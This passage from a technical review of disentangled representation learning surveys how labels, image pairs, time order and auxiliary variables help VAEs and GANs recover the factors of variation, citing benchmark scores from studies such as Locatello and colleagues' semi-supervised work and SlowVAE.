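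Estermann and Wattenhofer used the same DAVA settings for every dataset and compared DAVA with four other methods, averaging each one's scores over a range of regularisation strengths. This comparison is sensible because someone without labels can't find the best strength. With five seeds, DAVA's MIG on Shapes3D was 0.62, against 0.52 for the AnnealedVAE, the best of the others. On AbstractDSprites it was 0.23 against 0.15. On the rendered MPI3D images it was 0.12 against 0.11 for the β-TCVAE, a negligible difference given that DAVA's scores had a standard deviation of 0.09. On the FactorVAE metric, the AnnealedVAE beat DAVA on both Shapes3D and MPI3D.

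One DAVA run can replace a search over regularisation strengths, but it doesn't remove the variation between seeds, which was nearly as large as the score on MPI3D.

*Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) proposes another way to rank VAEs without labels. Its rankings correlated well with performance on later tasks, but the paper still calls selection without labels an open problem. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses UDR to choose settings for models trained on a language model's internal states. It calls unsupervised selection "a notoriously difficult problem", in part because the settings that fit the data best are usually not the ones that disentangle best.

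### Whether a higher score helps with later tasks

Selecting models for disentanglement makes sense only if disentangled codes are useful. A common argument is that they should reduce the number of labels a later task needs, because a predictor can read each factor from one latent. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the true factors from each model's code, using 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labelled images. They divided the accuracy with 100 labels by the accuracy with 10,000. A ratio near 1 means that the classifier does almost as well with 100 labels as with 10,000.

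Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio of accuracy with 100 labels to accuracy with 10,000. The clearest exception was Shapes3D with boosted decision trees, where models with higher MIG and DCI scores needed fewer labels. However, a useless code can also have a high ratio. A code whose accuracy rises from 20% with 100 labels to 22% with 10,000 has a ratio of 0.91, while one that rises from 50% to 80% has a ratio of only 0.63. Some AnnealedVAEs on the dSprites images with *Scream* backgrounds had high ratios for this reason.

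Disentanglement scores correlated with accuracy on the dSprites variants and to some extent on Shapes3D, but weakly or not at all on other datasets, such as Cars3D. The correlations that did appear could arise because codes with high scores contain more information about the factors, however that information is arranged. Locatello and colleagues also caution that few of their models were well disentangled, so better disentangled ones might have shown a benefit.

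The results are more positive for tasks that depend on how the information is arranged. Duan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between UDR and a measure of fairness in later predictions, and 0.56 between UDR and how quickly a reinforcement-learning agent learned. The agent needed about 66% fewer steps with the best-ranked model than with the worst. In 2019, van Steenkiste and colleagues found that disentangled codes sped up learning on visual reasoning puzzles, at least early in training. Estermann and Wattenhofer repeated part of that experiment and found that PIPE predicted puzzle accuracy about as well as the labelled metrics did. But they also cite studies by Montero and colleagues and by Schott and colleagues that found no advantage for disentangled codes on images outside the range of the training data.

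## How much a few labels add

Unsupervised methods learn very different codes from one seed to the next, and picking a good run without labels works only moderately well. Labelling a few images is the obvious remedy. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained more than 52,000 models to test how few labels are enough and how best to use them. They assumed that a researcher has plenty of unlabelled images but labels for only 100 or 1,000. In the four datasets they used, 100 labels cover 0.01% of dSprites, 0.02% of Shapes3D, 0.4% of SmallNORB and 0.5% of Cars3D.

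### Three ways to use the same labels

The simplest option is to train without labels and use them only to choose the model. Locatello and colleagues trained 36 models for each of four methods (β-VAE, β-TCVAE, FactorVAE and DIP-VAE-I), using six seeds for each of six regularisation strengths. They computed a disentanglement score on the labelled images alone and kept the model with the highest score.

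The semi-supervised option also trains on the labels. Its objective is

ELBO − β Rᵤ − γ Rₛ

where Rᵤ is the method's usual penalty, such as total correlation, and γ is the weight on a supervised term computed from the labelled images:

Rₛ = −Σᵢ [ zᵢ log σ(rᵢ) + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − σ(rᵢ)) ]

Here zᵢ is the label for factor i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and rᵢ is the encoder's mean for latent i. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers assign each factor a latent in advance, and any latents left over receive no supervision. The slope of Rₛ with respect to rᵢ is σ(rᵢ) − zᵢ, so the term pushes rᵢ towards the value where σ(rᵢ) equals the label, which is about 2.2 for a label of 0.9. This loss is the binary cross-entropy, which is normally used for yes-or-no labels, but it worked much better here than squared error.

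A labelled image provides information that, by Theorem 1, no number of unlabelled images can. In the theorem's scrambled code, an image with size 0.9 and brightness 0.5 has latents (0.82, 0.82). If σ(r) takes these values, Rₛ is about 1.3, compared with about 1.0 for the disentangled code. One label therefore favours the true code, but it can't rule out every other mixture, because some of them agree with the true code at that one point.

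For this option, Locatello and colleagues again trained 36 models per method, with six values of each weight and one seed. They trained on 90% of the labelled images and chose the model with the lowest Rₛ on the rest. With 100 labels, they had ten images for choosing the model.

The third option uses only the labels. The researchers train the same encoder to minimise Rₛ, with no decoder, reconstruction loss or KL term, and keep the best of six seeds.

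They repeated the first two options with worse labels, to imitate a person labelling quickly. Coarse labels had at most five values per factor. Each noisy label had a 10% chance of being random. Partial labels covered only two factors, chosen at random.

### Choosing with labels and training on them

A hundred labelled images were enough to choose good models. MIG and DCI disentanglement, computed on 100 images, ranked the models in much the same way as most of the scores computed on 10,000 images. An earlier study had found rankings from 100 labels a good deal less stable, but picking one good model out of 36 is presumably easier than ranking them all. A third score, SAP, did worse. It resembles MIG but depends on how accurately a classifier can predict a factor from a single latent, and 100 images cannot include all 183 types of car in Cars3D. Coarse and noisy labels made little difference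 to the choice of model, while partial labels made it somewhat worse.

Training on the labels as well usually did better still. Locatello and colleagues tested two versions of four methods, one that used labels only to choose a model and one that also trained on them. They then picked a dataset and a disentanglement score at random and checked which of the eight came first. With 100 labels, a version trained on them won 70.5% of the time if the labels were exact, 67.5% if they were noisy, 64.8% if they were coarse and 50.0% if they were partial. With 1,000 partial labels, it won 62.6% of the time.

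The size of this advantage depends on how the comparison model was chosen. In one-to-one comparisons with 100 exact labels, training on the labels beat models chosen by SAP 72–82% of the time, but beat models chosen by MIG only 54–65% of the time. The MIG comparison is fairer because MIG was better for choosing models. The last two columns of the table average these results over the four methods.

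| Labels | Best of eight, 100 labels | Against MIG choice, 100 labels | Against MIG choice, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 70.5% | 60% | 75% |
| Coarse | 64.8% | 57% | 71% |
| Noisy | 67.5% | 57% | 69% |
| Two factors only | 50.0% | 41% | 60% |

With 100 labels, training on them gives a modest gain. If the labels cover just two factors, it is better to use them only to choose a model, because a model that separates two factors well has probably separated the others too, whereas Rₛ shapes only the latents that have labels. The benefit of training on the labels is much clearer with 1,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 improved the semi-supervised models but not the models chosen with labels, since 100 had already been enough to find the best of them.

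The same pattern appeared when classifiers predicted the factors from the learned representation. With MIG as the selection metric, training on 100 labels did better in 51–62% of these comparisons, depending on the method, and training on 1,000 did better in 72–78%.

Locatello and colleagues draw a practical rule from the imprecise labels: it seems better to label more factors coarsely than fewer factors precisely.

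### Why the unlabelled images still matter

The encoder trained on labels alone did worse than the models that also saw unlabelled images, which is the main evidence that regularisers and labels complement each other. Ninety labelled images are too few for a network to learn from scratch how a toy's pose affects the pixels. The reconstruction loss can teach it which images are similar, and the regulariser and the encoder noise can narrow down the possible codes. The labels then identify which of the remaining codes has one factor per latent.

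Measurements of the codes support this account. Locatello and colleagues tabulated the mutual information between every factor and every latent. The table is diagonal for a disentangled code, and raising the weight on the supervised term brought it closer to diagonal. In their earlier study, strengthening the unsupervised regularisers had not reliably done so.

The labels-only encoder was a fairly weak baseline, though. It had six runs and nothing to tune, while each semi-supervised method had 36 runs and two adjustable weights. It also used no techniques for making better use of a small labelled set.

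Nie, Karras and colleagues (2020) ran a similar comparison in *Semi-Supervised StyleGAN for Disentanglement Learning*, with larger images, more labels and a stronger baseline. Their model, Semi-StyleGAN, has a generator that produces an image from a list of factors and an encoder that predicts the factors from an image. The baselines train the encoder without a generator, either on the unaltered labelled images or with MixUp, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. The table gives the MIG of the encoder's code.

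| Training | Isaac3D, 0.1% labelled | Falcor3D, 0.5% labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder on labels only | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Encoder with MixUp | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Semi-StyleGAN | 0.81 | 0.70 |

These percentages amount to about 740 and 1,170 labelled images. With that many labels, the generator still helped on Isaac3D, but MixUp helped as much, and on Falcor3D the three approaches performed about equally well. For comparison, the best method without labels reached a MIG of 0.40 on a smaller version of the Isaac3D images, and a β-VAE reached 0.23. Most of the improvement in the code therefore came from the labels.

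The generator can also be used to draw new pictures with chosen factors, but a good code doesn't guarantee that the generator can be controlled this way. Nie and colleagues measured this control with a version of MIG that compares the factors requested with the factors visible in the generated picture. Semi-StyleGAN scored 0.97 on Isaac3D. Without the loss term that makes the requested factors recoverable from generated pictures, it scored 0.13, although its encoder was still decent.

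They found that labelling 0.25% of Isaac3D (about 1,800 images) and 2.5% of Falcor3D (about 5,800) gave results close to full supervision, so 100 labels may not be enough for more complicated scenes. They also trained on photographs of celebrities, with 0.5% labelled for 40 yes-or-no attributes, but judged those results only by eye.

### The order of the values is a bias too

The supervised term adds the assumption that each factor is a quantity on a line, so an image with size 0.4 should have a latent between those of images with sizes 0.2 and 0.6. Locatello and colleagues tested how much this assumption matters by shuffling the values of each factor before training, so that the smallest shape might be labelled 0.6 and the next smallest 0.0. The shuffled labels still identify every value, and a code that matches them exactly still minimises Rₛ. The disentanglement scores ignore order, so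 shuffling can't lower them directly.

Shuffling the labels nevertheless reduced performance sharply. Against unsupervised models chosen by MIG, models trained on shuffled labels won only about 35% of comparisons with 100 labels and 45% with 1,000. Models trained on labels in their original order won 60% and 75%. Much of the benefit of training on labels therefore came from information about which values are close to each other.

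This knowledge is correct for positions and sizes, and it means the network does not have to see every value. It is wrong for shapes or types of car, whose numbering is arbitrary. The labels therefore introduced a new inductive bias, and they helped in training only when that bias suited the factors.

### The same network with and without supervision

An unsupervised model could also fail because its network cannot represent the factors. Zaharia, Peters and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing disentanglement of visual objects in semi-supervised neural networks*, ruled this out in a small test. Their images showed a white disc in front of a larger blurred blob, and the four factors were the two objects' horizontal and vertical positions. A four-layer encoder trained with supervision separated all four perfectly. A β-VAE with the same encoder separated them only partly, and higher values of β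 gave worse reconstructions and more entangled codes.

This one-page abstract reports no scores, so the size of the gap is unknown. The result fits the explanation based on encoder noise. Moving a round object sideways changes the picture as much as moving it up. If both positions vary over the same range, the noise does little to favour these axes over rotated ones, as Rolínek and colleagues found for factors of equal scale. A larger β can't make the noise favour these axes, but it does remove information.

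### Label budgets in later work

Labels can also be used after training to find out which latent carries which factor. In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) did this with models that learn from more than unlabelled images, for example from time sequences. For each factor, they fitted a regression on all the latents, with a penalty that favours using few of them, and then paired factors with latents to maximise the total weight of the pairs. They proved that, if the latents aren't too correlated, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of latents.

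The table gives the share of factors that the linear version paired with the wrong latent, averaged over 50 seeds. The last column shows how well the correct latent predicted its factor, where 1 is perfect.

| Model and data | 10 labels | 20 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | R² with 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE, simulated time series | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| iVAE, simulated time series | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
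| CITRIS-VAE, rendered objects | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| iVAE, rendered objects | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

A hundred labels were enough for nearly perfect pairing in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the iVAE had separated the factors badly. With more labels the pairing eventually became correct, but the paired latents still predicted their factors poorly. Replacing the linear regression with a neural network raised the R² only to 0.31. Labels used only to match latents to factors can't separate factors that the code has mixed. Träuble and colleagues could repair correlated factors because their correction was allowed to combine two latents.

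*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) tested how many labels a classifier needs when trained on learned codes. On Shapes3D, a classifier using the paper's flow-matching codes was 89.0% as accurate with 100 labels as with 10,000, compared with 86.3% for the best earlier method tested. The difference is small, and a high ratio does not necessarily mean high accuracy.

Work outside disentanglement also suggests that unlabelled data help most when labels are scarce. *Diffuse2Seg* (2026) describes a model that learns to outline objects in photographs without labels. After fine-tuning on 100 labelled images, it reached 93.5% of the recall of a model trained on 100,000. It matched that model's recall with 5,000 images and exceeded it by 1.4 points with 10,000.

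*Phenomenon-Graph JEPA* (2026) studies how to monitor heartbeat and breathing without contact. Pretraining on unlabelled recordings raised the main score from 28.7 to 36.3 when 1% of the labels were available, but only from 73.7 to 75.1 with all of them. In a second set-up, ordinary supervised training did better once it had all the labels, scoring 78.6 against 76.5 with pretraining. The test covered only ten participants, but it suggests that the advantage of unlabelled data may not last as labels accumulate.

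### Somebody has to name the factors

Labelling requires a list of the factors that vary between images. In the 52,000-model study, that list came from the programs or camera settings used to make the images, and it was complete except in the tests with partial labels. Three of the four datasets were computer renderings, and the fourth was photographs of toys. For a new collection of photographs, someone would first have to decide what varies, and the training would not be designed to give a separate latent to any factor they missed.

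Locatello and colleagues accept that their approach doesn't apply to data that people can't interpret. For data that people can interpret, they describe labelling as cheap because crowdsourcing workers could do it. The dSprites dataset supports this claim, since labelling a hundred images for five factors each takes 500 judgements. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), however, describes the human cost as enormous for models that need a label for every human-readable concept. The two assessments differ mostly because a realistic task can involve many more concepts and images.

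Some kinds of data have no labels for the factors. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) reports that this is true of every benchmark of real microscope images. Its solution is to train a model with weak supervision on synthetic textures, whose factors are known, and then transfer it to the real images, where the factors are only assumed to be present. Whoever designs the synthetic textures still has to decide which factors matter.

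Methods that replace labels with other biases often still require knowledge of the target factors. The mixing rules in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* handled correlated factors well, but the method assumes that the designer knows the target factors in advance. The paper lists finding them automatically as future work.

### Labels for a task do not fix the code

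Most labelled data are labelled only for a task, such as identifying a bird's species, and not for factors like pose or background. Training a network on many of these labels does not guarantee a well-organised internal code. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives an exact condition for when a network's predictions justify concluding that its code is well organised.

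We can divide a classifier into an encoder h, which turns the input into a code, and a head c, which turns the code into a prediction. Many pairs (h, c) produce the same predictions, and the set of all pairs that do so is called a fiber. The predictions determine a property of the code only if the code has that property for every pair in the fiber.

Most interesting properties fail this test. Take any classifier, add an extra number q(x) to its code, and let the head ignore it:

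new code = (h(x), q(x)), new head: c(u, v) = c(u)

Every prediction and the loss stay the same, but the code now contains whatever q contains. Sevetlidis did this with a classifier of celebrity photographs, adding 39 attributes that had nothing to do with its task. A separate predictor could then recover all 39 perfectly from the code, while the classifier's output didn't change. Sevetlidis notes that the construction guarantees this result.

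A more informative test used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background is a distraction. Sevetlidis trained networks with five objectives, matched so that average test accuracy was between 87.7% and 89.0% for each. The codes from ordinary training had about 36 effective dimensions, while those from two objectives that limit information had about two. A linear predictor could recover the background with 88.7% accuracy after ordinary training and 82.1% after one of the restricted objectives. The extra terms in the loss determined what the code was like, much as regularisers do in a VAE.

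Sevetlidis lists three ways to make a property of the code identifiable again: allow fewer kinds of encoder and head, add a rule that picks one pair from the fiber, or observe more than the predictions. The supervised term Rₛ already restricts the head severely, because it reads each factor from one latent through σ, which is one-to-one. Two encoders that predict the same factor values must therefore agree on those latents, but they can differ on the spare ones, which the head ignores as it ignores q(x). In a VAE, the KL term discourages the encoder from putting information in the spare latents. The semi-supervised β-TCVAE that Locatello and colleagues chose on Shapes3D left its spare latents unused.

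Under stronger assumptions, task labels do recover something. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) proves that ordinary classification can recover the factors up to a linear mixture if the classes are arranged suitably. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove a version in which the probability of each class depends on the factors z through a linear score for that class. If the code h has enough dimensions, every perfectly trained network has

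h(z) = Az + ν(z)

where A is a fixed matrix and ν(z) is anything the head ignores. The size and brightness code rotated by 45 degrees satisfies this, so enough task labels can still leave every factor mixed.

Zhou and Klindt also give conditions under which each latent matches one factor. The factors and latents must be non-negative, there must be exactly as many latents as factors, and training must penalise large latents while keeping their variance within each class fixed. Non-negativity rules out the rotated code, because a latent proportional to size minus brightness would sometimes be negative. The penalty discourages latents that add factors together. If, within a class, size and brightness both follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, a latent that carries size alone has an average square of 2. A latent equal to (size + brightness)/√2 also has variance 1, but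 its mean is 1.41 and its average square is 3, so the separate latent has a lower penalty.

In the simulations, every network recovered the factors almost perfectly up to a linear mixture. Only networks with non-negative latents, trained on sparse non-negative factors, also aligned each latent with a single factor, and they did so slowly. In this setting, training on the labels recovers the space of factors, and a regulariser on the size of the latents determines the axes within that space.

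Concept bottleneck models use both kinds of label. They first predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the task label from those concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) cut the concept labels on a set of bird photographs to 20% and 10%. The standard model kept only 16–37% of its task performance, while two other designs kept 86–93%, though each figure comes from a single training run. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026), networks with task labels on every image and concept labels on 5–50% of them stayed within 1.6 points of the task accuracy they had with full labels, but their concept accuracy kept rising as the concept labels increased.

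## Pairs, time order and other indirect supervision

Labelling a factor means naming it and recording its value. Even without labels, people often know something about their images, for example that two frames come from the same second of video, that two photographs show the same person, or when someone made a recording. Such information can distinguish between codes that single images alone cannot.

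Suppose two images differ only in size, 0.5 in one and 0.9 in the other. The disentangled code changes in one latent, while the scrambled code from Theorem 1 changes in both, from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.82, 0.82). Either image alone fits both codes equally well, but if the learner knows that only one factor changed, it can rule out the scrambled code. The two programmers from the earlier example publish identical sets of images, but if each makes pairs by redrawing one of their own two numbers, the pairs differ. The learner now has to match p(x₁, x₂), the distribution of pairs, which contains information that p(x) lacks.

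### Learning from pairs that share some factors

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, assume that each pair arises as follows:

  1. Draw a value for each of the d factors independently, and render the first image.

  2. Pick a random set S of factors for the two images to share. The other k factors will change.

  3. Copy the shared values, draw new values for the k others, and render the second image with the same generator.

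The learner sees the two images but not S. If the generator is smooth and invertible, the factors are continuous, and k is known and fixed, then any model of this form that matches the distribution of pairs recovers the factors, up to their order and a separate stretching of each one.

The proof first shows that, for a fixed S, the code must separate the shared factors from the changed ones. Varying S then isolates single factors. If some pairs share size and brightness and others share brightness and position, only brightness belongs to both sets. The theorem therefore requires that, for every factor, two draws of S can have only that factor in common. Taken literally, this condition excludes pairs that differ in one factor out of five, because any two sets of four shared factors have at least three in common. For those pairs, however, the first part of the proof is enough, because the changed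 factor is already alone in its group.

In practice nobody tells the learner k, so the Ada-GVAE guesses it for each pair:

  1. Encode both images, which gives two bell curves for each latent.

  2. Compute the KL divergence between the two curves, latent by latent.

  3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest of these divergences.

  4. Treat every latent below the threshold as shared, and replace its two curves with one that has their average mean and average variance.

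  5. Decode both images and apply the usual β-VAE objective to each.

Suppose the encoder's noise has standard deviation 0.2 on every latent and a change in size moves one latent's mean from 1.0 to 0.4. That latent's KL is 0.6²/(2 × 0.04) = 4.5, the others are near zero, and the threshold is 2.25. Only the latents that barely changed are averaged, which does no harm. If the code is rotated by 30 degrees, the same change moves two latents, with KLs of 3.4 and 1.1, and the threshold is 1.7. Step 4 then averages the second latent, so the decoder loses part of the change and reconstructs both images slightly inaccurately. Training can reduce this error by rotating the code back towards the factors.

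The guess can be wrong. At exactly 45 degrees both latents have a KL of 2.25 and pass the threshold, so this pair exerts no pressure. If k were known to be 1, the method would average one of them. The rule can also fail when the encoder is disentangled, although Locatello and colleagues write that it always finds the correct k in that case. With equal noise, a factor that moved less than about 70% as far as the one that moved most falls below the threshold and counts as shared.

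### Scores, and choosing a model without labels

Locatello and colleagues compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 models from the six unsupervised methods, on five datasets. The table gives median scores when the number of changed factors varied from pair to pair. The unsupervised columns show the highest median among the six methods for each dataset and metric.

| Dataset | MIG, best unsupervised | MIG, Ada-GVAE | DCI, best unsupervised | DCI, Ada-GVAE |
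|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| SmallNORB | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cars3D | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Shapes3D | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

The gains are large on Shapes3D and dSprites and negligible on SmallNORB. On MPI3D they show up in DCI disentanglement but not in MIG.

The pairs also made it possible to choose a model without labels. Locatello and colleagues kept the models with the lowest reconstruction loss on pairs, and this loss consistently tracked the disentanglement scores. An ordinary VAE's reconstruction loss doesn't track these scores, but here a mixed code loses information in step 4, which raises the loss. These models were competitive with unsupervised models that they had selected using full labels.

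The regularisation strength mattered less too, and in most cases β = 1, the plain ELBO, worked best. But the results depended on how informative the pairs were. Scores were highest when only one factor changed per pair and fell as more did, until the results resembled those of a β-VAE. Telling the model which factor had changed generally helped if no others had. If others had changed as well, it made the results worse, because the older methods that use this information assume it is complete.

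All the pairs came from benchmark images whose factors were already recorded, with new values drawn at random. Real pairs are unlikely to be this clean, and even with clean pairs the Ada-GVAE did poorly on the XYSquares images.

### What each kind of hint guarantees

A model trained on pairs could score well partly because of the network's inductive biases. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) aimed to separate the effect of supervision from the effect of these biases. They count a form of supervision as sufficient only if some learning algorithm succeeds with it for every generator in the permitted class. A bias that favours some generators doesn't help meet this standard, since it would fail on the rest.

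They also split disentanglement into two properties. Suppose the first latent is meant to represent size.

  - It is consistent with size if holding it fixed keeps the size fixed, whatever the other latents do.
  - It is restricted to size if changing it alone changes nothing but the size.

Disentanglement requires that holding a latent fixed keeps its factor fixed (consistency) and that changing the latent changes only that factor. Neither property implies the other. If a decoder sets size = z₁ and brightness = z₁ + z₂, holding z₁ fixed keeps the size fixed, but changing z₁ also changes the brightness. If size = z₁ + z₂ and brightness = z₂, changing z₁ affects only the size, but holding z₁ fixed does not keep the size fixed.

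| What the learner gets, for one factor | Guarantee for its latent |
|---|---|
| The factor's true value on each image | Consistent |
| Pairs known to share that factor | Consistent |
| Pairs in which only that factor changed | Restricted |
| Pairs with a note of which image has more of it | Consistent |

The guarantees assume that the model perfectly matches the joint distribution of the images and the hints. Even true labels for a factor don't stop its latent from affecting other things. For example, labels that cover only size fix how the latent represents size, but the decoder can still use that latent to help set the brightness.

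Shu and colleagues give rules for combining sources of indirect supervision. A set of latents is consistent with its factors exactly when the remaining latents are restricted to theirs. If one collection of pairs changes only size and brightness, and another changes only brightness and position, training on both guarantees that the brightness latent is restricted to brightness. If every latent is consistent with its own factor, every latent is disentangled, so shared-factor pairs or rankings for all the factors are enough. These results don't require the factors to be independent.

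Shu and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. When they supplied one of the three kinds of pair for every factor, MIG was consistently high on five datasets. They also trained 864 models on Shapes3D with supervision about single factors. Consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated across these models, even though each model had a guarantee for only one of the two. The supervision can't explain this correlation, so they attribute it to the models' inductive bias. They suspect that the correlation misled earlier researchers into thinking that labels or shared-factor pairs for one factor were enough to disentangle it.

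Pairwise hints can also be graded. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities*, Chen and Batmanghelich (2020) studied lung scans of people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Doctors judge its severity from two or three breathing measurements that are not obvious to turn into one number, but a program can compute how similar two patients are. Their VAE reserves some latents for the factor of interest and trains them so that distances between patients match the similarities. On five image collections, with one factor each, its MIG was more than 40% higher than the second-best method's.

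They supplied similarities for only 0.01% of all pairs, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images. For 60,000 handwritten digits, 0.01% is about 180,000 similarities, or three per image. For the 1,903 photographs in their face collection, it is only about 180. The similarities take little effort to obtain when a program computes them from existing measurements, as with the lung patients, but much more when a person has to judge each pair.

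### Time order

Video supplies pairs without anyone matching images. In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) took recordings whose statistics change over time, cut each one into segments, and trained a network to tell which segment each observation came from.

*Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (Hyvarinen and Morioka, 2017) introduces permutation-contrastive learning (PCL) for time series whose statistics stay the same over time. The network learns to distinguish pairs of neighbouring observations from pairs in which the second observation comes from a random time. To do so, it has to represent how each factor depends on its own past. The factors are identifiable if they are independent of one another and each depends on its past in a way that is, in a certain sense, non-Gaussian. For Gaussian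 factors, the method undoes only the nonlinear part of the mixing and recovers a linear mixture of the factors.

SlowVAE rests on a more specific assumption, that most factors barely change from one frame to the next and a few occasionally jump. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, give each factor the transition probability

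p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) ∝ exp( −λ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|^α )

where α = 2 is a bell curve and smaller values mean sparser changes. They proved that if α is below 2, the model has the right λ and α, the factors are independent and individually follow bell curves, and the model matches the distribution of frame pairs, then it recovers the factors up to order and sign.

The proof first shows that any alternative code must preserve lengths and distances, which leaves only rotations and reflections. The transition prior then has to rule out the rotations. If only the size changes between two frames, by 1, a disentangled code moves by (1, 0), and one rotated by 45 degrees moves by (0.71, 0.71). The table shows the sum of |change|^α over the two latents. A larger sum means the change is less likely under the prior.

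| α | Disentangled code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.68 |

With α = 2, the prior gives the codes equal probability. Below 2, it gives the disentangled code higher probability, provided that most changes involve a single factor. As the theory predicts, SlowVAE did much worse when Klindt and colleagues set α to 2.

To check the assumption, they measured more than 300,000 changes in the position and area of objects in natural videos. The changes were highly sparse, with a best fit near α = 0.5, while the model uses α = 1 because it makes the KL term easy to compute. The factors were not independent, though, since motion typically affects both an object's position and apparent size.

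The results depend on how the frames were made. The "jumps" columns use dSprites pairs with the sparse changes that the theory assumes, and the "natural" columns use simple shapes that follow movements taken from real videos. The table shows averages over ten seeds.

| Method | MIG, jumps | DCI, jumps | MIG, natural | DCI, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCL | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Ada-GVAE | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
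| SlowVAE | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

With natural movement, all three methods score badly and SlowVAE loses its lead. SlowVAE did better on outlines of pedestrians filmed from a car, where its mean correlation with position and size was 0.80 for frames about 0.15 seconds apart, against 0.68 for the Ada-GVAE and 0.59 for PCL. Klindt and colleagues suggest that the shape and angle factors in the other images distort the scores, because the metrics treat them as ordinary quantities. Despite its proof, SlowVAE also scored much worse when Zietlow and colleagues added faint patterns to Shapes3D, while PCL's score did not fall much.

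### An extra observed variable

Time is one example of an auxiliary variable, something observed alongside the image. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) extended the identifiability results to auxiliary variables in general. The paper connects these results to self-supervised methods, such as training a network to judge whether a sound belongs to a video frame.

Khemakhem and colleagues built the same idea into a VAE, called the identifiable VAE (iVAE). An ordinary VAE uses the same prior for all images, so it cannot rule out the rotated code. In the iVAE, the prior depends on the extra variable, which could be a class label, a time segment or a second measurement, and the latents only have to be independent given its value.

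Suppose size and brightness follow independent bell curves with variance 1 in the morning, and in the afternoon the variance of size rises to 4. A code rotated by 45 degrees has independent latents in the morning, but in the afternoon they have a correlation of 0.6, which breaks the model's assumption that the latents are independent at each time of day. If only the averages shift between morning and afternoon, the rotated latents stay independent at both times. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that when only the means of the bell curves change, the latents can be recovered only up to a linear mixture.

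In general, with n factors and k adjustable quantities for each, the extra variable must take at least nk + 1 values, and the settings of the adjustable quantities at those values must differ in enough directions. For example, two factors whose mean and variance both vary need at least five values. Under this and some smoothness conditions, the iVAE recovers the factors, except that their order may change and each may be stretched separately.

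In a simulation with 40 time segments and five factors, the iVAE's estimates had a mean correlation above 0.95 with the true factors, while a plain VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed to recover them. The iVAE also succeeded in a case where time-contrastive learning failed. Time-contrastive learning trains a classifier to identify the segment, and here the classifier could do that from a single observed variable without unmixing the others.

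According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), the guarantee requires an infinitely flexible generative model, an encoder that can represent the exact posterior, infinite data, and training that finds the global optimum. Khemakhem and colleagues also withdrew their claim for discrete observations after finding an error in the proof. Failures in practice are therefore unsurprising. For example, one of the iVAEs in the label-budget tests of Fokkema and colleagues separated its factors badly.

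### Labels from a pretrained model

A model that has already learned to connect images with text can supply labels. *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words* (Gabbay, Cohen and Hoshen, 2021) uses CLIP, which places images and text in one space so that an image lies close to text describing it. A user lists the attributes of interest and their possible values, such as "blond hair" and "red hair". For each value, the program labels only the K images closest to its description. Images that match no value, or several values of one attribute, stay unlabelled.

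Their method, ZeroDIM, trains a classifier for each attribute on the labelled images. On the rest, it penalises uncertain predictions, so that a prediction can't carry extra information about other attributes. Everything else about the image goes into a separate code, which noise and a size penalty keep small.

Gabbay and colleagues first tested this with true labels for two or three factors per dataset. With 100 labels per factor, ZeroDIM's MIG was 0.96 on Shapes3D and 0.48 on dSprites, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 for the semi-supervised β-VAE. The β-VAE was given labels with shuffled values, which was already known to hurt it, so the gap overstates ZeroDIM's advantage.

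The tests with CLIP labels used real photographs, including 70,000 faces, where nobody knows the true factors. Gabbay and colleagues edited one attribute at a time and used 40 existing classifiers to measure how much the other attributes changed. Each cell of the table gives that side effect (lower is better), then the strength of the intended change (higher is better).

| Attribute | TediGAN | StyleCLIP | LORD with CLIP labels | ZeroDIM |
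|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.39, 0.04 | 0.45, −0.07 | 0.41, 0.13 | 0.40, 0.12 |
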